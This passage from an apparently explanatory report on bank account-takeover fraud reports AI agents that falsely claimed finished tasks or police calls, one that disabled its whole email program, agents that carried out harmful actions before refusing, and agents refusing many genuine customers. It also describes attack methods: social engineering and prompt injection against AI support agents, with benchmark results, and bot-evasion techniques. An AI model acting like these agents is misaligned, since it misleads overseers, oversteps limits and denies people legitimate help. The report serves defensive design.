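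But Meta's phrase is accurate only if "the tool" excludes the faulty code, because the recovery system as a whole gave accounts to strangers. Meta hasn't said whether anything other than the chat used the faulty path. If an ordinary web form used it too, the AI was incidental, but if only the chat did, connecting the agent created the gap. Brian Westnedge of the security company Red Sift told Reuters that Meta had let the model take privileged actions without the access controls such actions need, which would be a fair criticism in either case.

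In a post on 1 June, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) said he thought the attack barely qualified as prompt injection, and advised companies not to let a support bot hand over an account in one step. He wrote this before Meta gave its explanation, but the advice holds whichever version of events is right.

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote in *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot* that Meta had probably blocked this particular tactic, but that there are many others that nobody can block as a class, because chatbots built on language models are not trustworthy enough for this job. That post also came out before the letter.

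Schneier's argument fits persuasion and injection well, since an attacker can try endless stories and instructions. It fits a missing check less well, because a rule that reset links go only to the address on file blocks every request for another address, however the attacker words it. Whether a company can trust a chatbot with account recovery therefore depends on the chatbot's task. Collecting a request and passing it to such a rule requires much less trust than deciding who owns an account.

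Under this rule, the agent also refuses honest customers who have lost both the phone and the old mailbox. To help them, a company must either have the agent ask for another kind of proof or let the model judge their story. The tests of persuasion and injection show that relying on the model's judgement would be risky.

### What the tests measure

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) is the least controlled of these tests. Six agents had their own virtual machines, email accounts and access to a chat server. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, and two on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks using the agents and trying to break them. The agents followed instructions from people other than their owners, disclosed sensitive information, and were vulnerable to someone posing as an owner.

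Several agents also reported finishing tasks that they had not finished. One had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its whole email program to protect a secret, without reliably checking that the secret was gone. The study describes failed attempts too, including a social engineering attempt that the agents rejected. It shows which agent failures can happen, but not how often, because twenty people trying whatever occurs to them don't produce a success rate.

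Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, built a much larger test. It simulates more than 50 services, such as Gmail and PayPal, in 14 areas, including customer service. Of its 6,682 tasks, 3,876 are attacks. In direct attacks the user is the attacker, as when an impostor writes to Larch's chat window. In indirect attacks an honest user makes a normal request, but the attacker has hidden an instruction in something the agent will read or use. Software then checks the simulated accounts for the harmful change.

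The test covers agent frameworks, the software that connects a model to its tools, running models such as GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at about 25%. Indirect attacks succeeded most often against Google's framework, at 55.7%, and direct attacks succeeded most often against the open-source OpenClaw running DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at 59.6%. These rates combine all 14 areas, so they aren't specific to support agents. They are high partly because Chen and colleagues refined each attack against a stand-in agent before using it, which few real attackers would do for every attempt.

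Agents were harder to subvert in services that handle money than in email and messaging, which is mildly reassuring for a bank like Larch. But agents built on OpenAI's and Google's frameworks often carried out the harmful action and then refused the request, probably because the model had issued several tool calls at once. Anyone reviewing the transcripts would find a refusal even though the account had changed, so Larch would need to look for fraud in its customer records as well as in its agent's conversations.

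*SEA* (Social Engineering Attack Benchmark; He, Han and colleagues, 2026) comes closest of the three to testing persuasion. It tests personal agents, which act for one user and can spend that user's money, so the attacker typically poses as a relative or colleague instead of a customer. People designed the 320 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English, with advice from anti-fraud specialists, taking about an hour on each. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 played the attacker and adjusted its approach to the agent's replies. An attack counted as successful if the agent lost any money or gave away sensitive information.

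He and colleagues ran the tasks once with deception alone and once with injected instructions added. The table gives the percentage of successful attacks for some of the models. The safety prompt adds instructions telling the model to be careful.

| Model | Chinese, deception only | Chinese, with injection | English, deception only | English, with injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 16.9 | 42.5 | not tested | not tested |
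| GPT-5.4 | 18.1 | 68.8 | 43.1 | 72.5 |
| GPT-5.4 with safety prompt | 0.6 | 45.0 | 16.3 | 70.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.0 | 15.6 | 40.6 | 23.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 52.5 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 27.5 |
| DeepSeek-v4 | 75.0 | 82.5 | 72.5 | 83.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.3 | 86.2 | 90.0 | 94.4 |

Deception alone breached all 11 models, but their losses varied widely. In the Chinese tasks, GPT-6 lost an average of ¥67 per task, while Qwen3-8B, a small open model, lost ¥3,536.

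Injection made the OpenAI models much easier to attack but made Claude Opus 4.6 harder to attack, apparently because signs of an injected instruction made it more cautious. A real attacker would use whichever method works better against a given model. On that measure, Claude Opus 4.6 was the hardest to attack in Chinese, at 35.0%, followed by GPT-6 at 42.5%. GPT-6 was the hardest when deception was the only method. A company that tested only one method could easily pick the wrong model.

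Newer models may resist these attacks better, but the evidence is limited. In the 160 Chinese tasks, attackers using deception alone succeeded about as often against GPT-6 (27 tasks) as against GPT-5.4 (29). With injection, they succeeded in 68 tasks against GPT-6 and 110 against GPT-5.4, a clear improvement. None of the three tests includes the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so current agents may be more resistant than those tested.

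SEA also varied whether the agent could check the attacker's claims. At the two easier levels, the agent could call the supposed relative, who would deny the story. At the third level, nobody was reachable, and the attack success rate rose sharply. At the fourth, accomplices answered the calls and confirmed the lie. Account recovery often resembles the third level because the proof is missing. It resembles the fourth when an attacker has redirected the customer's phone number and can answer the agent's call.

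Agents rarely verified suspicious claims even when they could. The best of the 11 models on this measure verified fewer than a third of them, and the average was about 15%. In some conversations, an agent said it had called the police when it had not. If a support agent wrote that it had alerted the account holder, Larch's investigators would have to confirm this in the tool log.

An agent that doesn't verify claims can avoid fraud mainly by refusing requests, including those from honest people. He et al. tested this with genuine requests from real contacts who would confirm them if asked. GPT-5.4 refused 45% of these requests, and 55% when given a safety prompt. Most other models completed more than 86% of the requests but verified fewer than 28% before acting.

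Suppose Larch's agent refused genuine customers as often as GPT-5.4 did. If four of every 10,000 recovery requests came from impostors, it would turn away about 4,500 genuine customers to stop at most four impostors. Many of those customers would phone the bank instead. Phone staff would get used to callers who say the chat agent wouldn't help them, and an impostor could say the same thing.

He et al. trained Qwen3-8B on attacks that another model kept revising, which cut the success rate of deception in the Chinese tasks from 84.3% to 38.8%. The untrained model had carried out every genuine request, mostly without checking, whereas the trained one refused 5% of them and completed 77.5% after checking. The drop in successful deception is large for a small model, but 38.8% is still far too high for a bank to rely on the model alone.

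He and colleagues note that the simulated apps lack MFA, limits on repeated attempts and payment delays. The results therefore measure what a model does without the protections a well-built tool could provide. Larch could use them as a warning about relying on the model's judgement as the only safeguard.

### Agents compared with staff

The researcher Ian Goldin told Krebs on Security that AI bots are as eager to help as human support staff and as vulnerable to trickery. The figures above don't show whether he is right, because neither Mandiant's cases nor Clorox's complaint gives a success rate for attacks on human staff to compare with SEA's. A proper test would give the same mix of deceptive and genuine requests to employees and to an agent with the same tools.

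Agents have an advantage in consistency because they receive the bank's full instructions in every conversation, whereas an employee may forget a step or skip it for a friendly caller. But the same instructions don't always lead to the same decision. When He and colleagues repeated part of SEA three times, success rates typically varied by about 7 percentage points between runs, which they attribute to differences in the attacker's side of the dialogue. An attacker can therefore rephrase the request and start a new chat, much as fraudsters call a contact centre again to reach another employee.

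AI agents don't get tired, so a caller can't wear one down at the end of a shift, but they also don't lose patience. The models in SEA took an average of about 38 rounds of conversation to identify an attack, counting the maximum for those that never did. Many employees would have hung up or asked a supervisor much sooner. The agents also tended to judge each request separately, so attackers could start with a trivial amount and work up to thousands.

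The largest difference is scale. At the rates in the earlier Larch example (four calls an hour, each with an 8% chance of success), taking over 20,225 accounts by phone would require about 63,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work. The Instagram attackers needed at most 44 days, and probably few of them were skilled at persuasion, since anyone could copy the request they used. Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) contrasts one support worker approving a fraudulent recovery with an AI agent repeating that mistake around the clock for anyone who finds the right prompt.

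A large team also has more chances to notice something odd. If employees had sent hundreds of reset links a day to unfamiliar addresses, one of them might have mentioned it to a manager, although Clorox says its help desk took five suspicious calls without objecting. An AI agent will raise an alarm only if its designers have built one, such as an alert when many resets go to addresses the accounts have never used.

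Once someone finds a fault, a company can fix software faster than it can retrain support workers. Meta closed the Instagram path for every account on the day it discovered the problem, while a company with hundreds of support workers would need weeks to change how they all handle calls. But the repair covers only the path that engineers know about. Isaac and Tan report that Meta paused one experiment, a chat for forgotten Instagram passwords, and left its other AI support products running while it checked similar recovery procedures for the same kind of fault.

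## How bot defences move attackers to other channels

The attacker in the Larch Bank example ran 200 chats an hour, more than anyone could type. Many organizations try to detect and block bots, which are programs that send requests automatically. A bot may work for an attacker or for an honest customer, like the budgeting service that reads Ruth Hale's transactions. Blocking bots makes attacks more expensive only in the channel where the defence runs. Under the payoff model, some attackers should then move their bots to another channel or pay people to do what the bots no longer can.

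### What the defences look at

The simplest signal is the rate of requests. Larch might block a network address after ten failed logins in an hour, since few customers mistype a password that often. An attacker can stay under the limit by using thousands of addresses, so defences also check the address itself. A login from a home broadband line is more likely to be a customer's than one from a data centre or an address with a history of attacks.

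Attackers can also get round limits on login attempts per address by using residential proxies, which are networks of home computers, phones and routers that relay other people's traffic. *2025 Advanced Persistent Bots Report* (Muwandi, 2025), written for F5, a company that sells bot defences, describes these networks. Some owners install the relay software for a share of the income, but F5's research suggests that most never knowingly agreed to it. Even the largest networks offer only a few million reachable addresses on a given day, but that is enough to send a million login attempts from a million different homes, which a limit per address would not stop.

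A website can also run a script that examines the visitor's browser. In *Detecting Bot Detection*, Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026) visited 10,000 popular websites with four automated browser set-ups. Of these sites, 15% blocked a version of Chromium that runs without a visible window, compared with 7% for the other set-ups. Three quarters of the blocks that affected only this browser came from its headers, which are lines of text that describe the browser and that any program can rewrite. But 46% of the sites also looked for traces that exist only in automated browsers, so many sites seem to collect better evidence than they use to decide which visitors to block.

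Behavioural checks examine how a visitor moves the mouse, types and goes from page to page. Puzzles, often called CAPTCHAs, are tasks meant to be easy for people and hard for software, such as picking out the pictures that contain a bus. Muwandi writes that bot operators have long found puzzles trivial to get round, and that the most advanced bots also imitate typing and mouse movements.

An app can ask the phone's operating system for a signed statement that it is the unmodified app running on a real phone, and Larch's server can refuse to answer without one. This would stop scripts that imitate the app's requests, but not an attacker who automates the genuine app on real phones.

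Gundelach and colleagues summarise two earlier studies of how often bots get past defences. Azad and colleagues found that sites with commercial defences blocked basic bots more than 75% of the time, but bots using less common browsers such as Safari got through up to 82% of the time. Venugopalan and colleagues bought traffic from 20 bot services and sent it to a test website, where 45% to 53% of it evaded detection. Checking the information each browser sent about itself for contradictions cut evasion by nearly half, leaving about a quarter of the bots undetected. A blocked attacker can therefore often change tools and stay in the same channel.

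### Why the website usually comes first

A website is the easiest channel to protect because bot defences can sit in front of it and run in every visitor's browser without anyone installing anything. These defences often come with the hosting. Gundelach and colleagues found the highest blocking rates at sites behind Cloudflare (37%) and Akamai (26%), two networks that deliver websites and sell bot detection. Rates ranged from 0% to 16% at providers that don't switch on bot detection by default.

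Protecting the app takes longer. Larch has to build the check into a new version and wait for customers to update, and until they do it must either accept requests from old versions or lock those customers out. The programming interface is harder still to protect, because there is no browser to examine and its legitimate users are also programs. Requests to programming interfaces and app servers may never run the code that inspects a browser, according to *Nearly two-thirds of tested websites fail every bot test* (Pogorelec, 2026), Help Net Security's report on a study by DataDome, another seller of bot defences.

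Automated phone menus, which ask callers to press keys or speak, tend to be the last channel to get bot defences. Browser scripts don't work on the telephone system, and a different department often runs it. Smartnumbers (2025), which sells protection against phone fraud, found that fewer than half of organizations had automated tools to flag suspicious calls. FF News gives survey figures of 44% for flagging calls from numbers on an internal blacklist and 39% for flagging unusual behaviour, such as several calls in quick succession. The other 61% are roughly in the position of a website that ignores repeated failures from one address, which most security staff would consider careless.

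Even websites are poorly protected against bots on average. Rijo (2026) reports in *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* that DataDome sent ten kinds of test bot to 21,491 popular sites, and 65.3% let all ten through. DataDome sells bot protection, so it has a commercial interest in this result. A bot that gets into a site also doesn't necessarily get into an account.

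Coming second also doesn't make the app permanently weaker. In F5's earlier data on login pages, apps had more bot traffic than websites before companies turned on F5's defences, and less afterwards. Muwandi attributes this to app developers getting richer signals from the device and having more control over their own software than a website has over a browser. Larch's app might go from being its weakest automated channel to its strongest within a year.

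### Where blocked bots go

Muwandi analysed more than 200 billion requests to F5's customers between November 2023 and September 2024, and compared companies that only monitored bots with companies that blocked them. In apps, the median share of requests from unwanted bots was 6.11% at the monitoring companies and 0.90% at the blocking ones. On websites, the share was slightly higher at the blocking companies (7.94%) than at the monitoring ones (7.04%). The blocked bots did not reach the companies' servers, but their operators kept sending them.

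The effect of blocking seems to depend on what the bots are after. On websites, the functions with less bot traffic under blocking tended to be those that criminals target, namely logins, card payments and password changes. Bots that copy prices and other content persisted, and Muwandi argues that their operators' businesses depend on the data. Account thieves, by contrast, can steal from somebody else. Muwandi also suggests that the programming interfaces behind apps are similar across companies, so a tool built to attack one can attack the next with little change, whereas an attack on a website has to fit that site.

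This comparison covers different companies, not the same companies before and after a change. A company under heavy attack has more reason to turn on blocking, which could explain the website result without any bot operator trying harder. F5 also can't track bots after they leave its customers. An attacker who gives up on one bank's login page may have moved to another bank, switched to the first bank's phone line or given up fraud, and F5's figures would look the same in each case.

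The clearest sign of attackers moving between channels dates from 2019. Akamai (2020) counted attempts at credential stuffing, in which bots try username and password pairs stolen from other sites. For most of the two years to November 2019, attacks on financial companies rarely went through programming interfaces (APIs). In May 2019, the share of all malicious login attempts on the sector that went through APIs jumped to more than 80%, and in October it was more than 75%, according to SecurityWeek. Akamai interpreted this as criminals trying to bypass security controls.

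Customers' habits don't change that much in a month, so attackers probably chose to move to programming interfaces. But Akamai sells protection for these interfaces, and it suggested other causes too, including a surge of stolen password lists on criminal markets. A handful of groups could have produced the jump. One attack on 25 August 2019 sent more than 19 million login attempts directly to programming interfaces, and 25 attacks of that size would account for the 473.5 million that Akamai recorded against financial companies' interfaces over the two years.

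Attacks on a newly protected website can also drop because the attackers have paused. Pogorelec reports that credential-stuffing campaigns come in waves, in which attackers launch a large attack, withdraw to refresh their password lists and change their infrastructure, and then return at full scale. If Larch turned on a new defence just before such a pause, it might mistakenly credit the defence or start looking for the attackers on its phone line.

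### Phone menus as a way to test stolen data

An attacker who has bought a list of stolen identity details needs to know which ones belong to a bank's customers. Testing them on the website would trigger its limits on failed attempts. The attacker can test them through the bank's phone menu instead, because callers usually hear a different response to a valid number than to an invalid one.

Pindrop's co-founder described such testing at a security conference in 2014. According to Threatpost, its researchers saw fraudsters work through a stolen list of Social Security numbers on a bank's phone menu until one matched a customer. The fraudsters could then try to deceive staff or attack the account online. Pindrop said watching for this activity could identify accounts at risk 16 days before the attack. The slides, *Lifecycle Of A Phone Fraudster* (Balasubramaniyan, 2014), include examples from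 a phone company, where automated callers searched for valid customer numbers, and a benefits provider, where fraudsters apparently used the menu to check details for false claims.

The information an automated phone menu asks for varies even within one bank. Krebs on Security (2020) reported that Citi's automated line asked for the last four digits of the customer's credit card in one test and a full Social Security number in another. Apple's staff had also accepted four card digits from the people who took over Mat Honan's accounts.

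More recent descriptions come mainly from vendors. A Smartnumbers article published by UK Finance describes criminals who probe phone menus for data that will help them empty an account or persuade its owner to send a payment. Atlanta Fed researchers noted in 2014 that some preparatory calls tried to change a mailing address or call-back number, which would undermine a later check. These accounts are consistent with attackers using whichever channel is easiest for each step. They don't show that better website defences drove attackers to the phone, because none of these sources compares phone activity before and after a website became harder to attack.

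### Paying people to pass the checks

Attackers can get past a puzzle that stops software by hiring people to solve it. Services that pay people to solve puzzles for bots have existed for years, and *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) cites earlier research that found prices as low as $1 per thousand puzzles. At that price, a puzzle would raise the cost of an attempt on Larch's website from 5 cents to 5.1 cents. An attacker who broke even with one success in 10,000 attempts would then need 1.02 successes. The puzzle might deter attackers who don't bother to hire anyone, but it would hardly affect organised ones.

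Many websites also require a phone number and send a code to it before they open an account. Merchants responded by registering accounts in bulk and selling them. Thomas and colleagues, cited by Mehta and Deshkumar, found that such merchants had registered 10% to 20% of all the accounts that Twitter later flagged as spam. The merchants earned between $127,000 and $459,000 in ten months.

Phone verification can still be a useful defence, because an account costs much more than a solved puzzle. Suppose Larch opened its chat window only to visitors who had registered a phone number, and each registered account cost an attacker $12. An average chat earns the attacker $10 and costs 50 cents to run, so buying a new account for every chat would lose them $2.50 per chat. If they could use each account for ten chats, the cost per chat would drop to $1.70 and they would make $8.30. The phone check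 therefore does little to deter attackers unless Larch also limits how often each account can chat.

Software can now hire people by itself. RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents post tasks for people and pay them. Mehta and Deshkumar collected all 303 tasks that were publicly visible on 20 February, which offered 12,049 places for workers. Programs posted 99 of the tasks, and people using the website apparently posted the rest. The median price was $25 per worker, and 37.5% of the tasks paid less than $10.

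Two researchers independently classified the tasks and identified six kinds of abuse.

| Kind of abuse | Tasks | Median price per worker |
|---|---|---|
| Opening accounts for someone else | 8 | $13 |
| Posing as another person, for example in job interviews | 4 | $60 an hour |
| Checking places, people or facts | 12 | $10 |
| Following or commenting on social media | 5 | $1 |
| Helping with one-time codes | 1 | $60 |
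| Signing up through referral links | 5 | $4 |

These rows add up to 35 tasks, but the study elsewhere counts 51 abusive ones, so the total is uncertain. The prices are offers, not completed sales. Workers had filled less than 3% of the places, and when a researcher did a small task as a test, nobody accepted the application or paid for the work. A program that posts a task may be following a person's orders, so the 99 tasks don't measure how often AI agents decided to hire someone.

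The study shows that this kind of help is cheap to request and that many people respond. The single request for help with one-time codes drew 79 applications. One automated system posted seven tasks asking workers to phone a public library and send the answers to a web address for software to process. A bank that received such a call would hear an ordinary person, who might not know what the information was for. The caller would pass a check for a human, despite not being the customer.

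Seven simple screening rules, such as flagging tasks that move the conversation to another messaging service, would have caught 51 abusive tasks and one harmless task. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote the rules after classifying the same tasks, so they would probably do worse on new tasks, especially once posters learned to avoid the rules.

### Software that makes phone calls

Attackers have also begun to use software instead of people to make phone calls. The Hacker News' *Fake Apple Support AI Calls Target Stolen-Device Owners* (2026) describes a criminal service that the security company SOCRadar disclosed in August 2026. Its customers held stolen iPhones that they couldn't resell because Apple's Activation Lock ties each phone to its owner's account. Using a single record of the victim, the service could contact the owner by email, text message, WhatsApp, recorded call or AI voice agent, and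 it charged credits for each contact. The voice agents spoke English, Spanish or Portuguese, claimed to be from Apple Support and asked for the phone's passcode.

SOCRadar recovered records of 200 AI calls made between August 2025 and May 2026, 179 of them to Brazil. They cost $19.24 in total, or about 9.6 cents each. The victim hung up on 100 calls, 48 ended after silence, 24 went unanswered, and 28 met an error or a busy line. The success rate is unknown because the records don't include how many passcodes the calls obtained, and a victim who read one out before hanging up would presumably be among the 100. The campaign was small, averaging less than one call a day.

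These calls went to customers, who can hang up on a stranger. An automated caller should have an easier time with employees on a phone line, who are paid to stay on and help. Mandiant judged that AI did not directly cause the breaches of 2025, which suggests that such callers were not yet important in the attacks on companies it investigated.

Even so, Larch can no longer assume that phone calls limit how many attempts an attacker can make. With automated calls at $1 each, the break-even success rate in the earlier example fell from 3% to 0.2%. SOCRadar's calls cost about a tenth as much, so one success in about 5,200 would be enough to break even. Many of those calls must have been short, though, and a 15-minute conversation would cost more.

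The number of people Larch employs still limits the attacker. Eighty automated calls an hour, at 15 minutes each, would keep 20 employees busy full time. Honest customers would wait longer, and somebody would probably notice. An attacker who wanted to stay hidden would have to call less often, which brings back some of the old protection. If Larch replaced its phone staff with AI voice agents that could answer any number of calls, it would remove this limit as well, and an attack might go unnoticed until customers complained.

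### Customers' own AI agents

Larch could never quite rely on the simplest defence, blocking all bots, because some bots work for customers. Known financial aggregators, which gather a person's accounts into one app, already made up 2% of the requests in F5's data. AI agents that browse and fill in forms for their users are now making it much harder to justify blocking all bots.

Estimates of how much traffic comes from bots differ widely, evidently because they count different things. *Content Independence Day, one year on*, written for Cloudflare by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, reports that more than half of internet traffic in 2026 is non-human. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), which also uses Cloudflare's data, gives 35.5% of web requests for the third quarter, and DataDome gives 26.5% for its customers over the year to June. Most AI traffic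 comes from crawlers, which collect pages for training and search and have no reason to access bank accounts.

Agents that act for individual users are a much smaller group, but their traffic is growing fast. Pogorelec (2026), in *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta*, reports that DataDome counted 58.2 million requests from AI agents using browsers in September 2026, up from 12.5 million in August. These requests equal less than 1% of the AI traffic DataDome sees in an average month. A third of them came from Muse, a personal agent that Meta made fully available on 22 September. In a sample of Muse's requests, 8.9% went to sensitive pages such as logins, payments and forms. Most of those went to forms. About a tenth, or roughly 1% of the sample, went to login pages.

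*Ecommerce confronts AI shopping agents ahead of holiday season* (Angelo, 2026) reports similar growth at another vendor, Cheq, which verifies shopping agents. Cheq saw a hundredfold increase, though this is hard to interpret without the starting number. *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (Rijo, 2026) cites a finding by HUMAN Security, which also sells bot defences, that 85% of agent requests in October 2026 went to product and search pages. So far, agents mostly browse and search for products, and relatively few request the high-risk actions that worry a bank.

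Ordinary bot defences are likely to block honest customers' agents and let attackers through. Muse runs on a virtual computer in a data centre, and 99.3% of the sampled requests came from cloud and similar infrastructure, so a rule that blocks data centres would stop an honest customer's agent but not an attacker using residential proxies. Some legitimate agents also disguise themselves. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents 30 agents, found six that present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection, and 21 with no documented practice of disclosing that they are AI.

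If Larch blocks Ruth's agent, Ruth may do the task on the website instead. But she may phone, as customers would if the chat agent refused them, and an employee would have to decide on weaker evidence. Or she may give the agent her password and let it pass as her, as some customers of large US banks have evidently done. In both of these last two cases, the block moves an honest request to a channel where Larch knows less about who is asking.

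### Signed identities for agents

A protocol called Web Bot Auth lets an honest agent prove which company operates it. Cloudflare proposed it in May 2025, and *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) explains how it works. The operating company creates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps the private one and publishes the other at a fixed address on its own website. The agent signs each request with the private key. Larch's server, or a security company in front of it, fetches the public key and checks that the signature matches. A program that copies the agent's name can't produce a valid signature without the private key.

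The signature proves only who sent the request. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a related protocol, notes that Web Bot Auth does not carry any permission from the user. If Ruth's agent asks Larch to change her email address, a valid signature from Meta shows that Muse sent the request, but not that Ruth wanted it or that she is the person instructing Muse. An impostor with her password could also use Muse, and the signature would be just as valid. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) adds that a simple script can use an authenticated agent identity, so the signature doesn't show that an AI model is involved either.

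The signature must cover the website's name, but it covers the contents of a form only if the agent adds a fingerprint of them, which most automated traffic doesn't need. For a change of email address, Larch would want the signature to cover the new address. Someone who copied a signature could reuse it until it expired. The draft standard recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours, while Cloudflare suggests about a minute because it doesn't check for reuse. If a thief steals a company's private key, the company can only remove the matching public key from its website and wait for other sites to refresh their copies.

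Signatures still help Larch count the requests from each operator. Without them, it sees many requests from data centres and has to guess which belong together. Signatures let it limit how many high-risk actions it accepts from one operator, or stop accepting them from an operator that lets impostors through. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* describes a category of signed agents that its business customers can manage as a group. Signatures also give operators a reason to police their users, because other companies can tell which agents cause trouble.

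Adoption of request signing was limited in late 2026. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent was the only one of the 30 agents in the 2025 index that signed its requests. Google began signing some requests from its agent in 2026, but it calls this experimental and advises websites to keep checking network addresses by default. Amazon signs browser traffic from its agent service, and Visa and Mastercard have built schemes for agents' payments on the same foundation. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, adopted the protocol on 1 September 2026, but it is not yet a finished standard.

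Meta seems to have started signing some requests from its Muse agent around 12 October without announcing it. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) cites Jérôme Segura of DataDome, who saw a relatively small number of signed requests and gave no percentage. In HUMAN's data, Muse sent 59% of all agent requests that month, so a bank that accepted only signed agents in October would probably have turned away most of the agents its customers were using.

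## Applying one policy to every channel

A request to change Ruth Hale's recovery email results in the same change to her customer record whether it comes from an AI agent, a caller or the chat window. Larch Bank can therefore base its rules on the change instead of the channel. The proof it requires then depends on what someone can do with a new recovery email, so an attacker who switches from chat to phone faces the same requirement.

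The channels can still work differently for customers. Ruth might show a passport in a branch and unlock a passkey in the app, and the bank can accept either. But every channel uses the same list of acceptable proofs for each action, and a policy engine outside the conversation applies the list.

### From request to approval

Every channel uses the same request format, which contains the action and its details (replace the recovery email with this new address), the account, the channel, the proofs and the account's recent history. The channel only reports what the customer wants, and the engine collects the proofs and the history from the bank's own systems. If someone typed the correct code from Ruth's phone at 10:04, the engine reads the record of it kept by the service that sent the code. The engine does not accept an employee's note that the caller passed, or a model's statement that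 it has checked, as proof.

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly et al., 2026) describes a policy engine for AI agents built on this principle. The engine intercepts each tool call, treats it as untrusted, and looks up the relevant facts in the database. If an attacker persuades the model that the customer has already agreed to something, the model can repeat the claim, but it doesn't satisfy any rule.

The engine needs the channel for its logs, but no rule has to mention it. A photo of a passport uploaded to a chat is weaker evidence than a passport handed to a clerk, so Larch can list them as different proofs.

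The engine can allow the request, refuse it or ask for more proof. If it allows the request, it issues an approval signed with a private cryptographic key. The approval names the action, the account and the new email address, expires after ten minutes and works once. The tool that changes email addresses checks the signature and compares the details with the change it is about to make. It rejects the change if either check fails, so an employee can't use an approval for one address to set another.

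Suppose an impostor opens a chat with Ruth's bank, gives her birthday, address and last payment, and asks to change her recovery email. The policy engine rejects the request because these facts aren't enough, and lists the proofs it would accept. The impostor then phones the bank and convinces an employee with a sad story. The employee submits the same request, gets the same answer, and sees that someone failed the check in the chat ten minutes earlier. The employee's screen has no button to change the email without approval, so deceiving the employee or the AI model isn't enough to get the change made.

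This works only if every change to the record goes through the tool. In the Instagram takeovers, Meta blamed a separate code path that lacked a check, and an old administration screen or an overnight data import could leave a similar gap at Larch. Sankar and colleagues say their guarantee likewise holds only if every tool call that matters goes through the engine and the engine's information is accurate. If a criminal has moved Ruth's phone number to another SIM card, the engine will correctly record that someone entered the right code but wrongly identify that person as Ruth.

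### Where the design comes from

Companies have long had the same problem with their internal systems. OASIS, a standards body, published the first version of XACML, a language for access rules, in 2003. Version 3.0 describes large companies that separately configure each system that enforces policy, such as the mail system and remote access. Changing a policy is then expensive and unreliable, and nobody can get a full view of the safeguards in force.

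In XACML, one component makes decisions and another enforces them. Other components write the policies and supply facts. A translator converts each system's requests into a common format, so a policy writer can write one rule for many enforcement points. At Larch, the engine makes the decisions and the tools enforce them.

Two other features of XACML are useful for account changes. Under its "deny-overrides" setting, one rule that denies a request overrides any number of rules that allow it. A policy can also attach obligations, which the enforcement point must carry out along with the action. If it can't, it has to deny access. If Larch made notifying the old email address an obligation, a breakdown in the notification system would stop address changes instead of letting them through silently.

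OASIS is working on a successor to XACML that doesn't depend on XML, the text format XACML uses. *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), still a committee draft in February 2026, keeps XACML's model and leaves the data format to separate specifications.

NIST adopted XACML's distinction between deciding and enforcing in its zero trust architecture, published in 2020. Under zero trust, a request isn't trusted just because it comes from inside the company's network. NIST compares older designs to an airport, where everyone past the security checkpoint counts as safe. It recommends moving the checkpoint as close as possible to whatever it protects. For Larch, that means checking at the customer record rather than the login page. NIST also warns against assuming that logging in entitles someone to whatever they request next.

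NIST says its zero trust principles don't apply to anonymous public services, and that organizations can impose only some policies on registered customers. Larch can't inspect Ruth's laptop as it inspects an employee's, but it can control its own tools, staff and AI agent, which make the changes to the customer record.

### How well outside checks work on AI agents

Many AI agents still have no separate check on whether their actions follow company policy. *LedgerAgent* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the model receives the policy as written instructions and decides whether an action complies. *LedgerAgent* instead stores the results of earlier tool calls and tests each proposed change against them. *PolicyGuide* (2026) similarly locks tools that change accounts until facts confirmed by other tools meet the policy's conditions.

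Sankar and colleagues measured the effect of such a check. They wrote 45 rules for simulated customer service at a shop, an airline and a phone company, and ran five open Qwen models, from very small to medium-sized, as the agents. The agents made at least 33 forbidden changes without the check and none with it.

The engine reduced task completion only slightly. The agents completed 72.7% of tasks without the engine, 68.9% when it refused calls without explanation, and 70.9% when it also explained which rule the call had broken. An explanation lets the agent correct the problem, for example by asking the customer to confirm. Larch's engine should therefore return the name of the missing proof instead of a plain refusal. This reveals little to an impostor, because the list of acceptable proofs is the same for everyone.

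The team also ran attacks from DTap, the test platform of Chen and colleagues. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, and that of attacks hidden in material the agent reads fell from 22.3% to 3.8%. But the agents, which could read the customer's own records but not change anything, completed only 12.5% of ordinary tasks, down from 53.1%. This result shows that a policy can easily become safe by refusing nearly everything. In the phone company's tasks, which required no changes, the engine didn't affect the completion rate.

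### A worked policy

Larch's policy has three levels of proof. "Facts" are things other people may know, such as a birthday or a recent payment. "One proof" means a password, a code the customer saved earlier, or a code sent to the phone or email address on file. "Full proof" means a passkey, a passport checked in a branch, or one of the combinations that NIST accepts for account recovery. The table applies to all six channels.

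| Action | Facts only | One proof | Full proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the account | Yes, with a notice | Yes, with a notice | Yes, with a notice |
| Tell the customer the address on file | No | Yes | Yes |
| Add a new password or passkey | Ask for more proof | After 14 days, with repeated notices | At once, with a notice, but no payments to new payees for 24 hours |
| Replace the recovery email | Ask for more proof | Ask for more proof | After 72 hours, with notices to the old address |

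Freezing an account requires little proof because it gives the caller nothing. A malicious acquaintance could freeze Ruth's account to annoy her, but she can unfreeze it with her passkey, and the engine can require a code after the second freeze in a month. Reading out an address requires more proof because, as in the attack on Mat Honan, a harmless-looking detail can let an attacker into an account elsewhere. If the policy covered only account changes, the chat agent could keep confirming addresses for impostors.

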